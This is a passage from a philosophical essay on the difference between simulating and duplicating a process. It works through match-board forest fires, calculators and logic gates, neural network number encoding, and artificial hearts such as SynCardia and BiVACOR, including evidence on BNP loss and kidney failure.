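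Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, raises a second difficulty. Whether two things are made of "the same stuff" depends on how finely we classify them. Her example is the long-running experiment in which the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues let twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria evolve in flasks. Three of the populations developed high mutation rates, and the researchers suggested that the same mechanism could work in wild *E. coli*, which are the same kind of organism, and in *Salmonella*, a close relative. But cell size in the flasks also grew in sudden steps, and the researchers suggested that a similar process might explain abrupt changes in the fossil record. That inference depends on whether beneficial mutations in the ancient populations were rare and spread quickly when they occurred, and hardly at all on what the organisms were made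 of.

Wendy Parker's objection is more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that two systems must be similar in the respects that matter, and that a computer can be similar to its target in this way without being made of the same material. The encyclopedia adds that a good computer model of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could.

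This objection works against Morgan's claim about knowledge, but it doesn't make a computer simulation a duplicate. People can learn more about orbits from a program than from a tabletop model with real masses, even though nothing in the program orbits anything. Parker's point about relevance also applies to duplication, since matches aren't trees and a chessboard isn't a forest floor. Brinz accepts this point and uses the model to determine which similarities are relevant. By this standard, Lenski's flasks could duplicate the evolution of long-dead animals relative to a model of mutations spreading through a population, but not relative to a model of how those animals grew.

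Winsberg distinguishes experiments from simulations by researchers' reasons for trusting them. Researchers trust a simulation because they believe they know how to build good models of the target, and they often trust an experiment because they believe its object and the target are of the same kind. This may be the right way to classify research, but it can't be the test for duplication, because a row of matches burns the same way whatever anyone believes about it.

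### How exact the match must be

A duplicate has to agree with its target only within the margin of error that we already accept when we say that the model describes the target. Requiring perfect agreement might rule out duplicates altogether, because no real fire follows the four rules perfectly. Brinz argues that every scientific model faces this problem, and that scientists handle it by allowing a margin of error.

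The reply is reasonable, but when agreement is only approximate, errors can add up. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of the trees will burn, and we accept errors of up to 5 percentage points. A forest that loses 55 percent and a board that loses 65 percent both fit the model, though they differ from each other by 10 points.

According to *A review of wildland fire spread modelling, 1990-present 3* (2007), Beer and Enting published experiments with a real match board in 1990. They placed matches at random on a grid and compared the fires with percolation theory, which also lets fire pass only between close neighbors. The theory correctly predicted that fires would last longer as the density of matches rose toward the threshold, but it couldn't reproduce the measurements. Burning clusters of matches radiated heat and convection narrowed the plumes of hot gas, and the theory includes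 neither effect. Real matches therefore duplicate a fire relative to such a model only if the margin is wide enough that the general trend has to agree but the numbers don't.

The matches departed from the theory partly because they behaved like a real forest fire, which also radiates heat and produces plumes. It is therefore odd to count these errors against them, since a system can fit a simple model worse by being more like the target. The experiment also illustrates Morgan's point about confounding results, because a program containing only the rules would not have produced these effects.

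Real forests need a wide margin too, because Brinz's definition compares the model with the target cell by cell and step by step, and nobody can predict a wildfire tree by tree. Researchers have had more success with overall statistics. *Percolation in real Wildfires* analyzes satellite images of three burned areas and finds that they match percolation clusters very well on most measures of shape, although their outlines differ and their centers are denser. If this kind of agreement is enough, two fires can duplicate each other even if they spread differently in every detail.

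We can sometimes use a different model instead of a wider margin. In one version in *Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames*, a burning tree ignites each neighbor only with a certain probability. A match that fails to light the next one breaks Brinz's second rule, but under this version we should expect that to happen occasionally.

### Germany and Portugal

Another objection concerns the details that a model leaves out. Relative to the forest-fire model, a fire in northern Germany duplicates one in western Portugal even if the two places differ in railroads, architecture and elevation, because the model leaves these out. But then it seems that we could keep adding omitted details to our descriptions of the fires until we had described both countries in full, and Germany would duplicate Portugal.

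Brinz answers that the model describes a fire, not a country, so neither Germany nor Portugal could be what it models. A critic could respond that it is a very inaccurate model of Portugal, since models often leave out nearly everything. Brinz replies that a model of something must at least allow us to draw conclusions about it, even if they are wrong. We can draw conclusions from the forest-fire model about how far a fire will spread, but none about Portugal as a country.

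The reasoning that rules out the absurd case also limits what the matches duplicate. The model doesn't cover smoke, sparks that fly over a river, or which plants grow back. By Brinz's own test, it is a model of how fire spreads from tree to tree, so the matches duplicate only that spread relative to the model. Calling them a duplicate of "a forest fire" is convenient shorthand, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know about smoke.

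### Choosing the model

Brinz defends the reliance on models by pointing out that simulation also depends on them. A program based on the four rules and a program based on Richard Rothermel's 1972 model of fire spread are different simulations of the same fire. Nobody has to write a model down, or even think of one, before making a duplicate. A lazy student playing with matches on a chessboard duplicates a forest fire as well as a conscientious student who is studying the model, because the model describes both boards correctly.

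Once we agree on a model and a margin of error, whether something is a duplicate is therefore a factual question. But small changes to the model can change the answer. Brinz's four rules leave out part of Drossel and Schwabl's original model. In that model, as Clar and colleagues describe it, new trees sometimes grow on empty ground, and lightning sometimes ignites a tree that has no burning neighbor. Burned matches don't grow back, so the match board doesn't duplicate a forest relative to the original model. The height of the land is irrelevant in Brinz's example, but *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread* (2026) studies a forest-fire model weighted by terrain. Relative to that model, a duplicate of a fire in the mountains would need slopes.

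A more abstract interpretation has the opposite effect. Clar and colleagues also describe the three states as excitable, excited and refractory (temporarily unable to be excited again). If a model's variables stood for these states, and its rules stood for any process that passes excitation between neighbors, then an outbreak of measles could duplicate a forest fire. This is reasonable if we are talking about how things spread, though it sounds wrong if we are talking about fires.

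The model has to be true of the target, including what it implies about causes, so the choice of model isn't arbitrary. If general relativity is right, no force pulls the planets into their orbits, so even the solar system fails the condition on processes relative to the classical model. But a true model can still leave out a great deal. Brinz holds that what is relevant depends on who is asking and why, and this works well for fires. Someone deciding where to cut a firebreak needs a model of spread, while someone worried about air pollution needs a model of smoke, and they can give different answers about the match board without contradicting each other.

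Brinz's definition works less well for minds. Whether a patient is in pain doesn't seem to depend on what a doctor wants to know, so if pain requires duplicating some process in the brain, there should be a fact about which process it is. The definition can't identify that process. Under the definition, a silicon neuron could duplicate a nerve cell relative to a model that includes only voltages and currents, but not relative to one that also includes the movement of ions, which is among Brinz's own conditions for duplicating a brain. Both models could be true of the same cell, so someone who wants to know whether the circuit could help produce a feeling would still need a reason to prefer one.

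## Calculators and logic gates

A simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. If a phone app simulates a pocket calculator from the 1970s and someone enters 17 × 23, the app shows 391, which is as correct and useful as the same answer from the original. People who think a computer could have a mind often use this example to answer the comparison with storms, because simulating a calculation seems to be the same as carrying it out.

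### Milk and proofs

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave an early version of the argument in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), in which three students argue about whether machines could think. Pat, a biology student, insists that a simulation is never the real thing. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether computers then do only fake calculations. Pat admits the answers are right but thinks a cash register understands nothing and merely turns its gears. Sandy replies that if calculating had to feel the way it feels to a schoolchild, a program for genuine calculation would have to make careless mistakes and doodle on its paper.

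Sandy also adapts a joke of Dennett's that cash registers can't really calculate because they can only spin their gears, and can't really spin their gears either because they can only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people can't calculate, because their neurons also follow the laws of physics. The joke shows that a machine can turn gears and calculate at the same time, but not which machines calculate. Sandy concedes that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane.

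In his comments on the dialogue *The Turing test* (1981), which he and Hofstadter reprinted in their anthology *The Mind's I*, Dennett explains why simulating a sum differs from simulating a hurricane. He accepts Searle's point that a simulated cow would give no milk, but at best a representation of milk, which nobody can drink. But if a simulated mathematician printed Euclid's proof that no finite list contains every prime number, it would be odd to complain that this was only a representation of a proof. Euclid's argument is that multiplying the primes on the list together and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list. Dennett adds that the proof has to be a good one. We might learn something about mathematicians' mannerisms from a simulation that printed gibberish, like the gibberish on scientists' blackboards in cartoons, but its output wouldn't be a proof.

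Milk has to contain certain fats, proteins and sugars, and a description of them provides no nourishment. A proof, however, consists of statements that follow from one another. It remains the same proof when someone copies it from a blackboard onto paper or into an email, because each copy carries all the information that makes it that proof. The same is true of a sum or a song, so a machine that produces the right information in any readable form has produced an actual proof, sum or song.

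This argument is about products, and a real product doesn't have to come from the usual process. A photocopier, for example, produces real proofs without proving anything. To show that a simulated mathematician does mathematics, we would have to look at how it arrives at its proofs and whether it can find new ones.

The medium can also matter when an answer has to arrive on time. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, points out that a program on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2 until a physical machine runs it. He then compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Similarly, he says, correct software for intercepting missiles would be useless if it ran a thousand times too slowly. Dennett therefore thinks that only organic brains may be fast enough to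 control intelligent behavior, though he also thinks that the right program, run fast enough, would be a mind.

### Whether calculators add

Some philosophers deny that even the original calculator adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske agreed with Searle in his lecture *Machines and the mental* (1985) that adding machines don't literally add. On this view, people do the adding with the machines, much as a carpenter drives in a nail with a hammer.

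Searle and Dretske have different reasons for this view. Searle held that symbols in a machine mean something only because people interpret them. From the 1990s he went further and held that computation itself exists only relative to an observer. He suggested that someone could find a pattern matching the word processor WordStar in the moving molecules of a wall. Dretske thought that a state is really about something, as a belief is, only if natural selection or learning gave it that role. On his view, even an exact copy of a person, formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no real beliefs, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. None of the three criteria for duplication takes history into account, so a machine could meet all three and still not add by Dretske's standard. But a machine that learned might acquire the right history.

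A wall fails Chalmers's test of reliable causes. The philosopher John Haugeland adds that a system must be able to systematically write and read back its symbols, which rules out chance patterns in a wall. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser quotes Dretske's remark that some people resist crediting machines even with addition, for fear that "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". Hauser finds it ironic that so many arguments deny machines minds because they lack emotion and sense perception, when the abilities we are tempted to grant them, such as calculation, are the higher ones that traditionally distinguished humans from animals.

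The dissent applies equally to the app and the original calculator. Neither adds if adding requires understanding numbers, and both do if it requires only that the right keys reliably lead to the right digits. The dissent is a stronger objection in the case of the simulated mathematician, because a human mathematician understands proofs, and a correct printed proof doesn't show that whatever printed it understood it too.

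### An electronic gate and a magnetic gate

Calculators do arithmetic with logic gates, small devices that combine signals whose value is either 0 or 1. An AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, while every other sum of two single digits is 0 or 1, so an AND gate that takes the two digits as inputs outputs the digit to carry.

Most AND gates are electronic. In a simple design, two transistors act as switches on the same wire, one after the other, and current gets through only when both are on. With V for voltage, Brinz describes the result as follows:

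V_out = V_high if V_x ≥ V_threshold and V_y ≥ V_threshold; otherwise V_out = V_low

A magnetic gate uses the direction of magnetization instead. Let "down" stand for 1 and "up" for 0:

M_out = down if M_x = down and M_y = down; otherwise M_out = up

An engineer can build such a gate by putting a tiny magnet among three others so that it settles in the direction most of them push it. If the engineer fixes one of the three at "up", the middle magnet settles at "down" only when the other two both point down.

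The two devices have no relevant physical quantity in common, but the table for AND describes both correctly. Brinz therefore counts them as duplicates of each other relative to the model of an AND gate. They are not duplicates relative to an electrical model, which would include the voltages and currents. Computations are usually called medium-independent because we can specify one completely without mentioning any particular physical quantity or process. A computer performs the same computation whether it stores its data magnetically on a hard disk or as trapped electrons in a solid-state drive. Medium independence, which some philosophers dispute, explains why a calculator made of unusual parts is still a calculator.

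This is also why the argument doesn't extend to fires. The forest-fire model uses a grid of numbers and simple rules, as a computation might, but it describes burning trees, which aren't computing anything and whose physical material is part of what is being modeled.

Searle is right that interpretation has some role here. If we relabel the magnetic gate so that "up" stands for 1 and "down" for 0, the output is now 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same magnets form an OR gate. But the labels don't affect the magnets. The output still points down only if both inputs do, and no relabeling could make it depend on only one of them.

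### One tape and two

Two machines can give the same answer to every question and still work differently. The standard examples are Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that the mathematician Alan Turing used to define computation. A one-tape Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which rule applies next. A two-tape machine has a second tape with its own head.

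The second tape doesn't let the machine solve any more problems. A one-tape machine can keep the contents of one tape in its odd squares and those of the other in its even squares, with marks to show where the two heads would be. To imitate one step of the two-tape machine, it runs along the tape to find both marks, then goes back to make the changes.

One-tape and two-tape machines work differently. Suppose the task is to check whether a string of 1,000 letters reads the same in both directions. A two-tape machine can copy the string to its second tape, return one head to the start, and compare the letters as the heads move in opposite directions. This takes about 3,000 steps. The obvious method on a one-tape machine is to move back and forth between the ends of the string, comparing one pair of letters at a time, which takes about 500,000 steps.

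Brinz concludes that the one-tape machine can simulate the two-tape machine but doesn't duplicate it. A model of computation doesn't specify the medium, so the tapes could be paper or anything else that works, but it can require two of them. It can also specify whether steps happen one at a time or all at once, and whether each part interacts only with its neighbors.

This qualifies Copeland's claim that an exact simulation of a computation is itself that computation. The one-tape machine performs the same computation if that means giving the same answers to the same questions, but not if it means taking the same steps in the same arrangement of parts. The calculator app could fail this stricter test too. Many early pocket calculators worked through a number one digit at a time, whereas a modern phone might add all the digits at once and still get the customer's bill right.

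### Doubling a number

Brinz applies the stricter test to artificial neural networks, which many researchers use as models of computation in the brain. Such a network consists of units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which stands for the strength of a synapse, adds up the results, and applies a simple function φ. For a unit with two inputs:

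a = φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and a is the unit's activation. Most networks use a φ that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and the weights are 2 and −0.35, the activation is 1 − 0.07, or 0.93. If both inputs double, the activation doubles to 1.86. If they double again, it becomes 3.72.

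An analog circuit could represent the activation as a voltage, with one volt for each unit of activation. The voltage would then rise from 0.93 to 1.86 to 3.72 volts.

A digital computer usually stores the activation in floating-point code, which resembles scientific notation. One binary digit gives the sign, eight give an exponent E, and 23 give a fraction F. A positive number has the value:

2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

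For 0.93, E is 126 and F is about 0.86, since half of 1.86 is 0.93. Doubling the number adds 1 to E and leaves F alone. If a charged memory cell stands for 1, the three activations look like this:

```
value   sign   exponent   fraction                  charged cells
0.93    0      01111110   11011100001010001111011   19
1.86    0      01111111   11011100001010001111011   20
3.72    0      10000000   11011100001010001111011   14
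```

Doubling the activation twice doesn't double any voltage in the memory. The first doubling charges one more cell. The second flips all eight cells of the exponent and leaves fewer cells charged than at the start, although the activation is now four times as large.

For this reason Brinz argues that an ordinary computer simulates a neural network without duplicating its computation. A duplicate has to contain a measurable quantity, of any kind, for each activation and weight. When the number in the model grows by half, the quantity has to grow by half too. Each unit also has to act directly on the units it is connected to.

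A device made of wood and string can meet these conditions. Brinz cites a mechanical neural network that Schaffland and Schöning described in 2023, in which the distance each wooden lever moves sideways corresponds to a unit's activation. Strings and pulleys, whose positions correspond to the weights, connect the levers. Levers suit multiplication because a point twice as far from the pivot moves twice as far for the same tilt. By Brinz's definition, this tiny network duplicates a neural computation that a supercomputer could only simulate.

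Requiring a physical quantity to be exactly proportional to the number it represents seems too strict. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. On a 25-centimeter scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is about 7.5 centimeters, and so is the distance from 2 to 4, so doubling a number adds a fixed length instead of doubling the length. A slide rule is a standard example of an analog calculator, so it would be strange to say that it only simulates multiplication. We could instead require only that some quantity increase as the number does, which would include slide rules but still exclude the memory cells.

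Even the looser demand has an odd result for digital calculators, because nothing in a pocket calculator need rise steadily with the number on its display. So the original calculator would only simulate addition, just as the app does, relative to a model whose variables are whole numbers. Both could duplicate addition relative to a model whose variables are single binary digits, because a digit has only two values and no proportions to preserve. But the answer is equally real whichever model we choose, so Brinz's distinction doesn't separate real sums from fake ones.

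### Whether a stored number is like a temperature

Brinz considers the objection that we are looking for the activation at the wrong level. A cup of tea has a temperature even though no single molecule in it does. Similarly, perhaps the 32 memory cells together have the property of representing 0.93 even though no single cell has that value, and this property does double when the activation doubles.

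Brinz accepts that high-level properties can be real and measurable, but denies that this is one of them. Tea at 80 degrees is hotter than tea at 40 whatever scale we use, because the motion of the molecules determines which is hotter. But the order of stored numbers changes with the code we use to read them. For example, the binary patterns 0111 and 1000 stand for 7 and 8 when read from left to right, but for 14 and 1 when read from right to left. This reverses their order, though nothing in the cells has changed.

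This reply is only partly convincing, because the rest of the machine limits which codes fit. Suppose a digital thermostat turns on the heating whenever its stored number falls below 20. If the owner reads the patterns backward, the heating will still come on at the same room temperature, because the circuits respond to some patterns as lower than others regardless of how anyone reads them. But this order depends on how the circuits respond to the cells. The same cells could have a different order if they were connected to different circuits, whereas hot tea warms a cold spoon without any such arrangement.

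Another reply, which doesn't depend on codes, is that the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than the cells for two unconnected ones, as Brinz notes, citing Kohár (2024). In both cases, any influence has to pass through the processor. One simulated neuron affects the next only because the processor carries out the rule, much as the student does by lighting each candle on the chessboard by hand.

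But this objection applies to the layout of ordinary computers, not to digital code itself. An engineer could give every neuron its own small digital circuit and wire it directly to its neighbors. The chip would then have the right connections, but still no quantity that doubles when the activation doubles. Brinz would deny that the chip duplicates the network, but would have only the argument about codes to support this.

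### Virtual neurons

Another objection draws on a 2017 paper in which, as Brinz reports, Chalmers argued that virtual objects really exist and that events in virtual reality really take place. If so, a brain simulation might contain real virtual neurons with real virtual voltages, and reading a number from the program would count as measuring a virtual voltage. That voltage would double whenever the model required it, so the simulation would be a virtual duplicate.

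This wouldn't help with storms or fires, since Chalmers grants that virtual properties differ from the physical ones they mirror. The argument is more likely to work for computations, where any property that changes in the right way will do. Brinz rejects it there too, drawing on Kohár and Beisbart. Kohár doubts that virtual events cause anything in the way that physical events do, and a duplicate needs parts that really affect one another. Beisbart (2024) argues that a computer's calculations are "too poor to determine what the objects really are". For example, the forest-fire program's calculations don't settle whether it contains virtual trees or virtual patients.

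Beisbart's argument works well against virtual trees but seems weaker against virtual computations. A logic gate can be an AND gate whether its inputs represent votes or open valves, so it may not matter that the program doesn't specify what its numbers represent. Kohár's doubt is more serious. Changing the number for one virtual neuron changes the numbers for others, and Chalmers would count this as causation because he thinks an influence that passes through a processor can preserve causal topology. Brinz, however, requires the parts to act on each other directly. Chalmers and Brinz therefore disagree about whether indirect influence is enough, and calling the neurons real doesn't settle that.

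### The criteria applied to computation

The calculator app meets the causal-powers criterion if we count the effects that depend on its answer, such as a customer paying the right amount. Similarly, a program that imitates a neural network has the same outward effects as the network if it runs fast enough. If we look at single units instead, the program meets the criterion only if one unit can count as influencing another through a processor.

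The physical-quantities criterion handles logic gates poorly. Voltage varies in one AND gate and magnetization in the other, so by this criterion neither duplicates the other, although an engineer would call both real AND gates. For the same reason, the lever network would not count as a duplicate of an electronic one.

The governing-equations criterion comes closest to ordinary judgment about gates. Both gates follow the rule for AND, and they pass even on the strict reading, because with only two values nothing has to grow in proportion. The lever network also passes on the strict reading, but an ordinary computer running a neural network passes only if we count coded numbers as its own quantities. People usually say that such a computer runs a neural network, not that it merely simulates one, so the strict reading departs from common usage here.

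Following the same rule as a logic gate is enough to duplicate what the gate does, because the process being reproduced is a computation. This wasn't enough for fire, since the candles on the chessboard followed a fire's rules without spreading any fire by themselves. If the process we want to reproduce in a nerve cell is its computation, a silicon neuron that follows the cell's equations could duplicate it without containing any sodium.

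## Artificial hearts

A computer model of a heart can show every chamber filling and emptying, but it pumps no blood. In a 2014 essay quoted by communication professor Ned O'Gorman in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle used this example and wrote that computer models were useful for designing artificial hearts, but that such a model "is not an actual functioning causal mechanism." An artificial heart has to duplicate a real heart's power to pump blood.

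A computer model of a blood pump only simulates pumping, because it moves no blood, however accurate its predictions are. *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (Bagley, 2026), an article for the American College of Surgeons, describes how one team chose the shape of a new pump. The team tried dozens of designs, guided by computer models of the flow. The models often failed to predict how the pumps would behave, so the team relied on bench tests with real blood.

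### Two devices

A natural heart is two pumps side by side. The right ventricle sends blood to the lungs, and the left ventricle sends it to the rest of the body. Each ventricle is a chamber with muscular walls that relax to let blood in and squeeze to push it out, while valves keep the blood moving in one direction. The flow from each ventricle is the volume it pumps per beat times the number of beats per minute. A ventricle that pumps 70 milliliters per beat at 70 beats per minute moves 4.9 liters per minute.

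The SynCardia heart copies this design. Surgeons remove both ventricles and all four valves, then attach two artificial ventricles to the upper chambers, the atria, which stay mostly in place. Inside each artificial ventricle, a flexible membrane separates blood from air. A driver outside the body sends a burst of air through a tube in the patient's chest wall, which pushes the membrane against the blood and forces it out through a valve. When the air escapes, blood flows in through another valve. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* gives a stroke volume of 70 milliliters and a maximum flow of 9.5 liters per minute, which takes about 136 strokes per minute. According to Michigan Medicine, the early drivers weighed 418 pounds and kept most patients in the hospital, while the portable one weighs 13.5 pounds.

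In the main clinical study of the device, 79 percent of patients survived until they received a donor heart, compared with 46 percent of a control group. The researchers didn't assign patients to the groups at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Picard Medical (2026), the manufacturer's parent company, reports more than 2,100 implants and describes a patient who lived on the device for 1,636 days before a transplant in February 2026. *Picard Celebrates Patient Living a World-Record of Over Eight Years* (Picard Medical, 2025) reports that a patient in Belgrade was still alive 2,900 days after the operation. Both cases are exceptional, since patients spend an average of months on the device.

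The BiVACOR heart, the pump that Bagley's engineers were designing, works differently. Its only moving part is a disc with vanes on both sides, which spins inside a titanium housing. Electromagnets suspend the disc so that it never touches the housing. The vanes on one side fling blood toward the lungs, and those on the other fling it toward the rest of the body. The flow never stops or reverses, so the device needs no valves. Its maker, also called BiVACOR, says that briefly speeding up the disc once per second gives the patient a pulse.

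Five American patients received the device between July and November 2024. All five later received donor hearts and left the hospital, and the longest wait was 27 days (New Atlas, 2025). A man in Australia then lived with the device for 105 days and became the first person to go home with it, according to Monash University's *Australia's first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success* (2025). Two later patients in Australia died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review pointed to how their blood pressure and blood-thinning drugs were managed, and did not blame the device. US regulators have allowed the study to expand to 20 patients, but as of March 2026 the additional 15 had not yet received their devices.

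A useful artificial heart also has to pump more when the patient is active. Bagley reports that the BiVACOR's flow rose with exertion in the American patients, although nobody adjusted the pump. This happens because a rotary pump running at a fixed speed moves more blood when the pressure difference between its outlet and inlet is smaller. Walking squeezes blood from the leg veins toward the pump, which raises the pressure at the inlet.

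A natural heart pumps more when more blood returns to it, because the extra blood stretches the muscle and stretched heart muscle contracts harder. This effect is called the Frank–Starling law. *The First Autoregulated Total Artificial Heart Implant in the United States* (Schroder, McCartney and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Aeson, an artificial heart from the French company Carmat, also raises its output when filling pressure rises. Natural and artificial hearts can therefore respond to the same change in the same direction, even though their mechanisms are very different.

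### Hormones and the kidneys

Hearts also make hormones. In 1981 the physiologist Adolfo de Bold and his colleagues injected rats with an extract of heart atria, and the rats excreted more salt and their blood pressure fell. *The Impact of Natriuretic Peptides on Heart Development, Homeostasis, and Disease* recounts how this led to the discovery of a hormone now called ANP. The ventricles release a related hormone, BNP, when too much blood stretches them. BNP widens blood vessels, suppresses hormones that make the body retain salt, and helps the kidneys excrete salt and water. When surgeons remove the ventricles, they also remove the main source of BNP.

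Many patients' kidneys fail after the operation. *Renal function after implantation of the total artificial heart* (Shah, 2020) cites studies in which between 19 and 62 percent of patients needed dialysis. In an American registry, 29 percent of those who had not needed dialysis before the operation needed it afterward. But these patients are extremely ill before the operation, and many have had too little blood reaching their kidneys for days. The pump can also damage red blood cells, which harms the kidneys. The high rate of kidney failure therefore doesn't prove that the missing hormone is the cause.

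Doctors have tested this by giving patients nesiritide, a synthetic form of BNP. *Role of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide and Effect of Nesiritide* (Delgado, Wadia and colleagues, 2005) reports on three patients with the AbioCor, an earlier artificial heart. Their kidney function had declined despite normal circulation, and it rose and fell with the dose of the drug. In a study by Shah and colleagues, all five patients developed kidney problems, and the drug increased their urine output three- to fourfold. In a third study, ten patients received the drug from the time of surgery, and nine avoided dialysis.

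None of these three studies had a comparison group. *Effect of recombinant-BNP-infusions on renal function following total artificial heart-implantation* did compare 11 patients who received BNP with 11 who did not, and found less need for dialysis in the treated group (p = 0.008). If the treatment made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But this was a review of old records, and doctors may have treated the two groups differently in other ways.

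Even a clear benefit from the drug wouldn't prove that its absence caused the problem. Coffee, for example, can wake up a driver who is tired because he slept badly. BNP also increases urine output in healthy people, so it might have helped these patients whatever was wrong with their kidneys. But Delgado's patients had not responded to ordinary diuretics, which suggests that the hormone did something those drugs could not.

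Later experience was less encouraging. At Shah's hospital, nearly two-thirds of patients needed dialysis even though doctors routinely gave them BNP. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Nesiritide and Renal Function After the Total Artificial Heart*, a randomized trial that could have helped settle the matter, began in 2013 but stopped the next year because it could not recruit enough patients. It enrolled two, according to a copy of its record on Syfrah. The manufacturer later stopped making the drug.

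The body may partly make up for the loss. Delgado and colleagues recommend withdrawing the drug slowly as patients' own BNP levels return to normal, and they infer that tissues outside the ventricles also make the hormone. In a study of patients who lived with a SynCardia heart for over a year, summarized by 3BL Media, 30 needed dialysis after surgery and 22 of those recovered kidney function. In another account of the same study, only 26 percent of the 47 patients needed dialysis, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The study also covered only the patients who survived longest, and those who died earlier may have had worse kidneys.

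The evidence makes it likely that losing BNP harms some patients' kidneys, but not that it explains most of the kidney failure.

### Beating, nerves and repair

Most of the evidence about living without a strong pulse comes from left ventricular assist devices, pumps that help a weak heart without replacing it. The newer ones are rotary pumps, and patients with them suffer strokes, bleeding in the gut and leaking heart valves. *Development of an Anatomy-Mimicking, Wave Transport-Preserving Mock Circulation Loop* describes a weakened pulse as the suspected main cause. A weakened pulse may do this by affecting the cells that line blood vessels, which respond to the friction of blood flowing past them. *Pulsatile Physiological Control of Blood Pump-Cardiovascular System Based on Feedforward Compensation* explains that steady flow can produce too little friction to keep these cells working normally.

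Making a rotary pump pulse may help, but it can also increase damage to red blood cells. Borchers, Österlein Kück and colleagues (2025), in *Pump‐Induced Hemolysis of Speed Modulated Axial‐Flow Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, tested two models of assist pump on a bench in six-hour runs at either a constant or a varying speed. Varying the speed destroyed more red blood cells in at least one of the models.

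People can nevertheless live for years with a weak pulse. *The evolutionary origins of dementia* cites a study of 200 patients with rotary assist pumps, 45 percent of whom were alive after four years, and a later study in which 51 percent were alive after seven. Most of these patients still had a weakly beating heart, so they are only a rough guide to life with a rotary artificial heart and no ventricles. Their hearts also still made hormones. According to *Biomarkers in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Device*, animals with assist pumps still release the heart hormone ANP when the pressure in their veins rises.

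Nerves from the brain speed up a natural heart before a race or during a fright, often before the body needs more blood. An artificial heart has no such connection, so it responds only after the flow of returning blood has changed. The same is largely true of a transplanted human heart, which people still consider a heart. The surgeon has to cut its nerves, and although some may grow back over the following years, at first the heart speeds up only slowly, as adrenaline reaches it through the blood.

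Natural hearts also maintain themselves. At 100 beats per minute, a heart beats more than 50 million times a year, and its cells replace their worn-out proteins as they go. A SynCardia membrane bends just as often but can't repair itself. In the study of 47 long-term patients, the device failed in 10 percent of cases, and two patients died when a membrane tore. BiVACOR's engineers deal with this by removing the parts that wear out. The company aims for its device to last at least 20 years, but patients haven't used it for nearly long enough to prove that it will.

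### Three readings of "the same causal powers"

O'Gorman asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror, grow stronger with exercise, or be eaten and digested. If not, he argues, it is a real artificial heart in only one respect. He concludes that duplication is a poor test of what is "really artificial," and suggests a continuum from concepts through models to duplicates.

If a duplicate needed all of a heart's causal powers, his examples would refute Searle, but hardly anything would be a duplicate. A donor heart would not count because its nerves don't respond to terror, and neither would a heart that was slightly heavier or had a different pattern of arteries. After a year without training, even an athlete's own heart would not count as a duplicate of what it was before.

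Duplication can be partial, as O'Gorman says, but a simulation doesn't gradually turn into a duplicate by becoming more accurate. This is a problem for the view that simulation and duplication lie on a continuum. Adding detail to a computer model, down to every fiber of the heart's muscle, makes it more like a heart in one sense but no closer to moving blood, which a crude air pump from the 1960s could already do.

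Another reading would require the reproduction to belong to the natural kind "heart." This excludes both devices, since hardly anything that cardiologists know about hearts in general applies to a titanium disc. But the requirement excludes the machine that keeps the patient alive and includes the diseased heart that the surgeon removed. We can therefore use it to determine whether the surgeon has put in another heart, but not whether the patient's blood is circulating.

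On the remaining reading, which Brinz adopts, a device needs only the powers relevant to the phenomenon in question. Both devices have those powers if the phenomenon is the circulation of blood. O'Gorman's questions about terror and digestion are relevant only if the phenomenon is terror or digestion.

But even "pumping blood" needs a careful description. In 1969 the surgeon Denton Cooley implanted the first artificial heart in a person. Bagley reports that it moved blood very well at first, but it destroyed red blood cells so rapidly that the patient's kidneys failed, and after 64 hours he needed an emergency transplant. Unlike a pump for oil or water, a heart has to deliver blood that can still carry oxygen, so its relevant powers include leaving the red cells mostly intact.

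### Organ, signals and cells

How well a reproduction matches a heart depends on how finely the two are compared. In 2019 a team led by Tal Dvir at Tel Aviv University printed a heart about the size of a rabbit's. The researchers took fatty tissue from patients, turned its cells into stem cells, and grew these into heart muscle and blood vessel cells. Using a gel made from the same tissue, they printed the cells as a heart with chambers and major blood vessels. The muscle cells could contract, but not together, so the heart could not pump.

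| | Organ: pumps enough blood | Signals: hormones and nerves | Cells: made of heart tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynCardia | yes | neither | no |
| BiVACOR | yes | neither | no |
| Transplanted heart | yes | hormones, but no nerves at first | yes |
| Failing heart | no | both, often with excess BNP | yes |
| Printed heart | no | not established | yes |

The printed heart matches a real heart at a finer grain than the SynCardia does, with the right cells in roughly the right places, but it would be useless to a patient with heart failure. A finer match is therefore not always a better one, and matching a target at a fine grain doesn't ensure a match at a coarser one. If the printed heart matched a real one in every detail of its cells, including how they connect and when they contract, it would pump. It matches only in the types of cell and their rough arrangement, which isn't enough to make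 it pump.

A failing heart releases more of the hormone BNP than a healthy heart does, and the amount increases as the failure worsens. A comparison based only on hormone output would therefore rank a failing heart above a healthy one.

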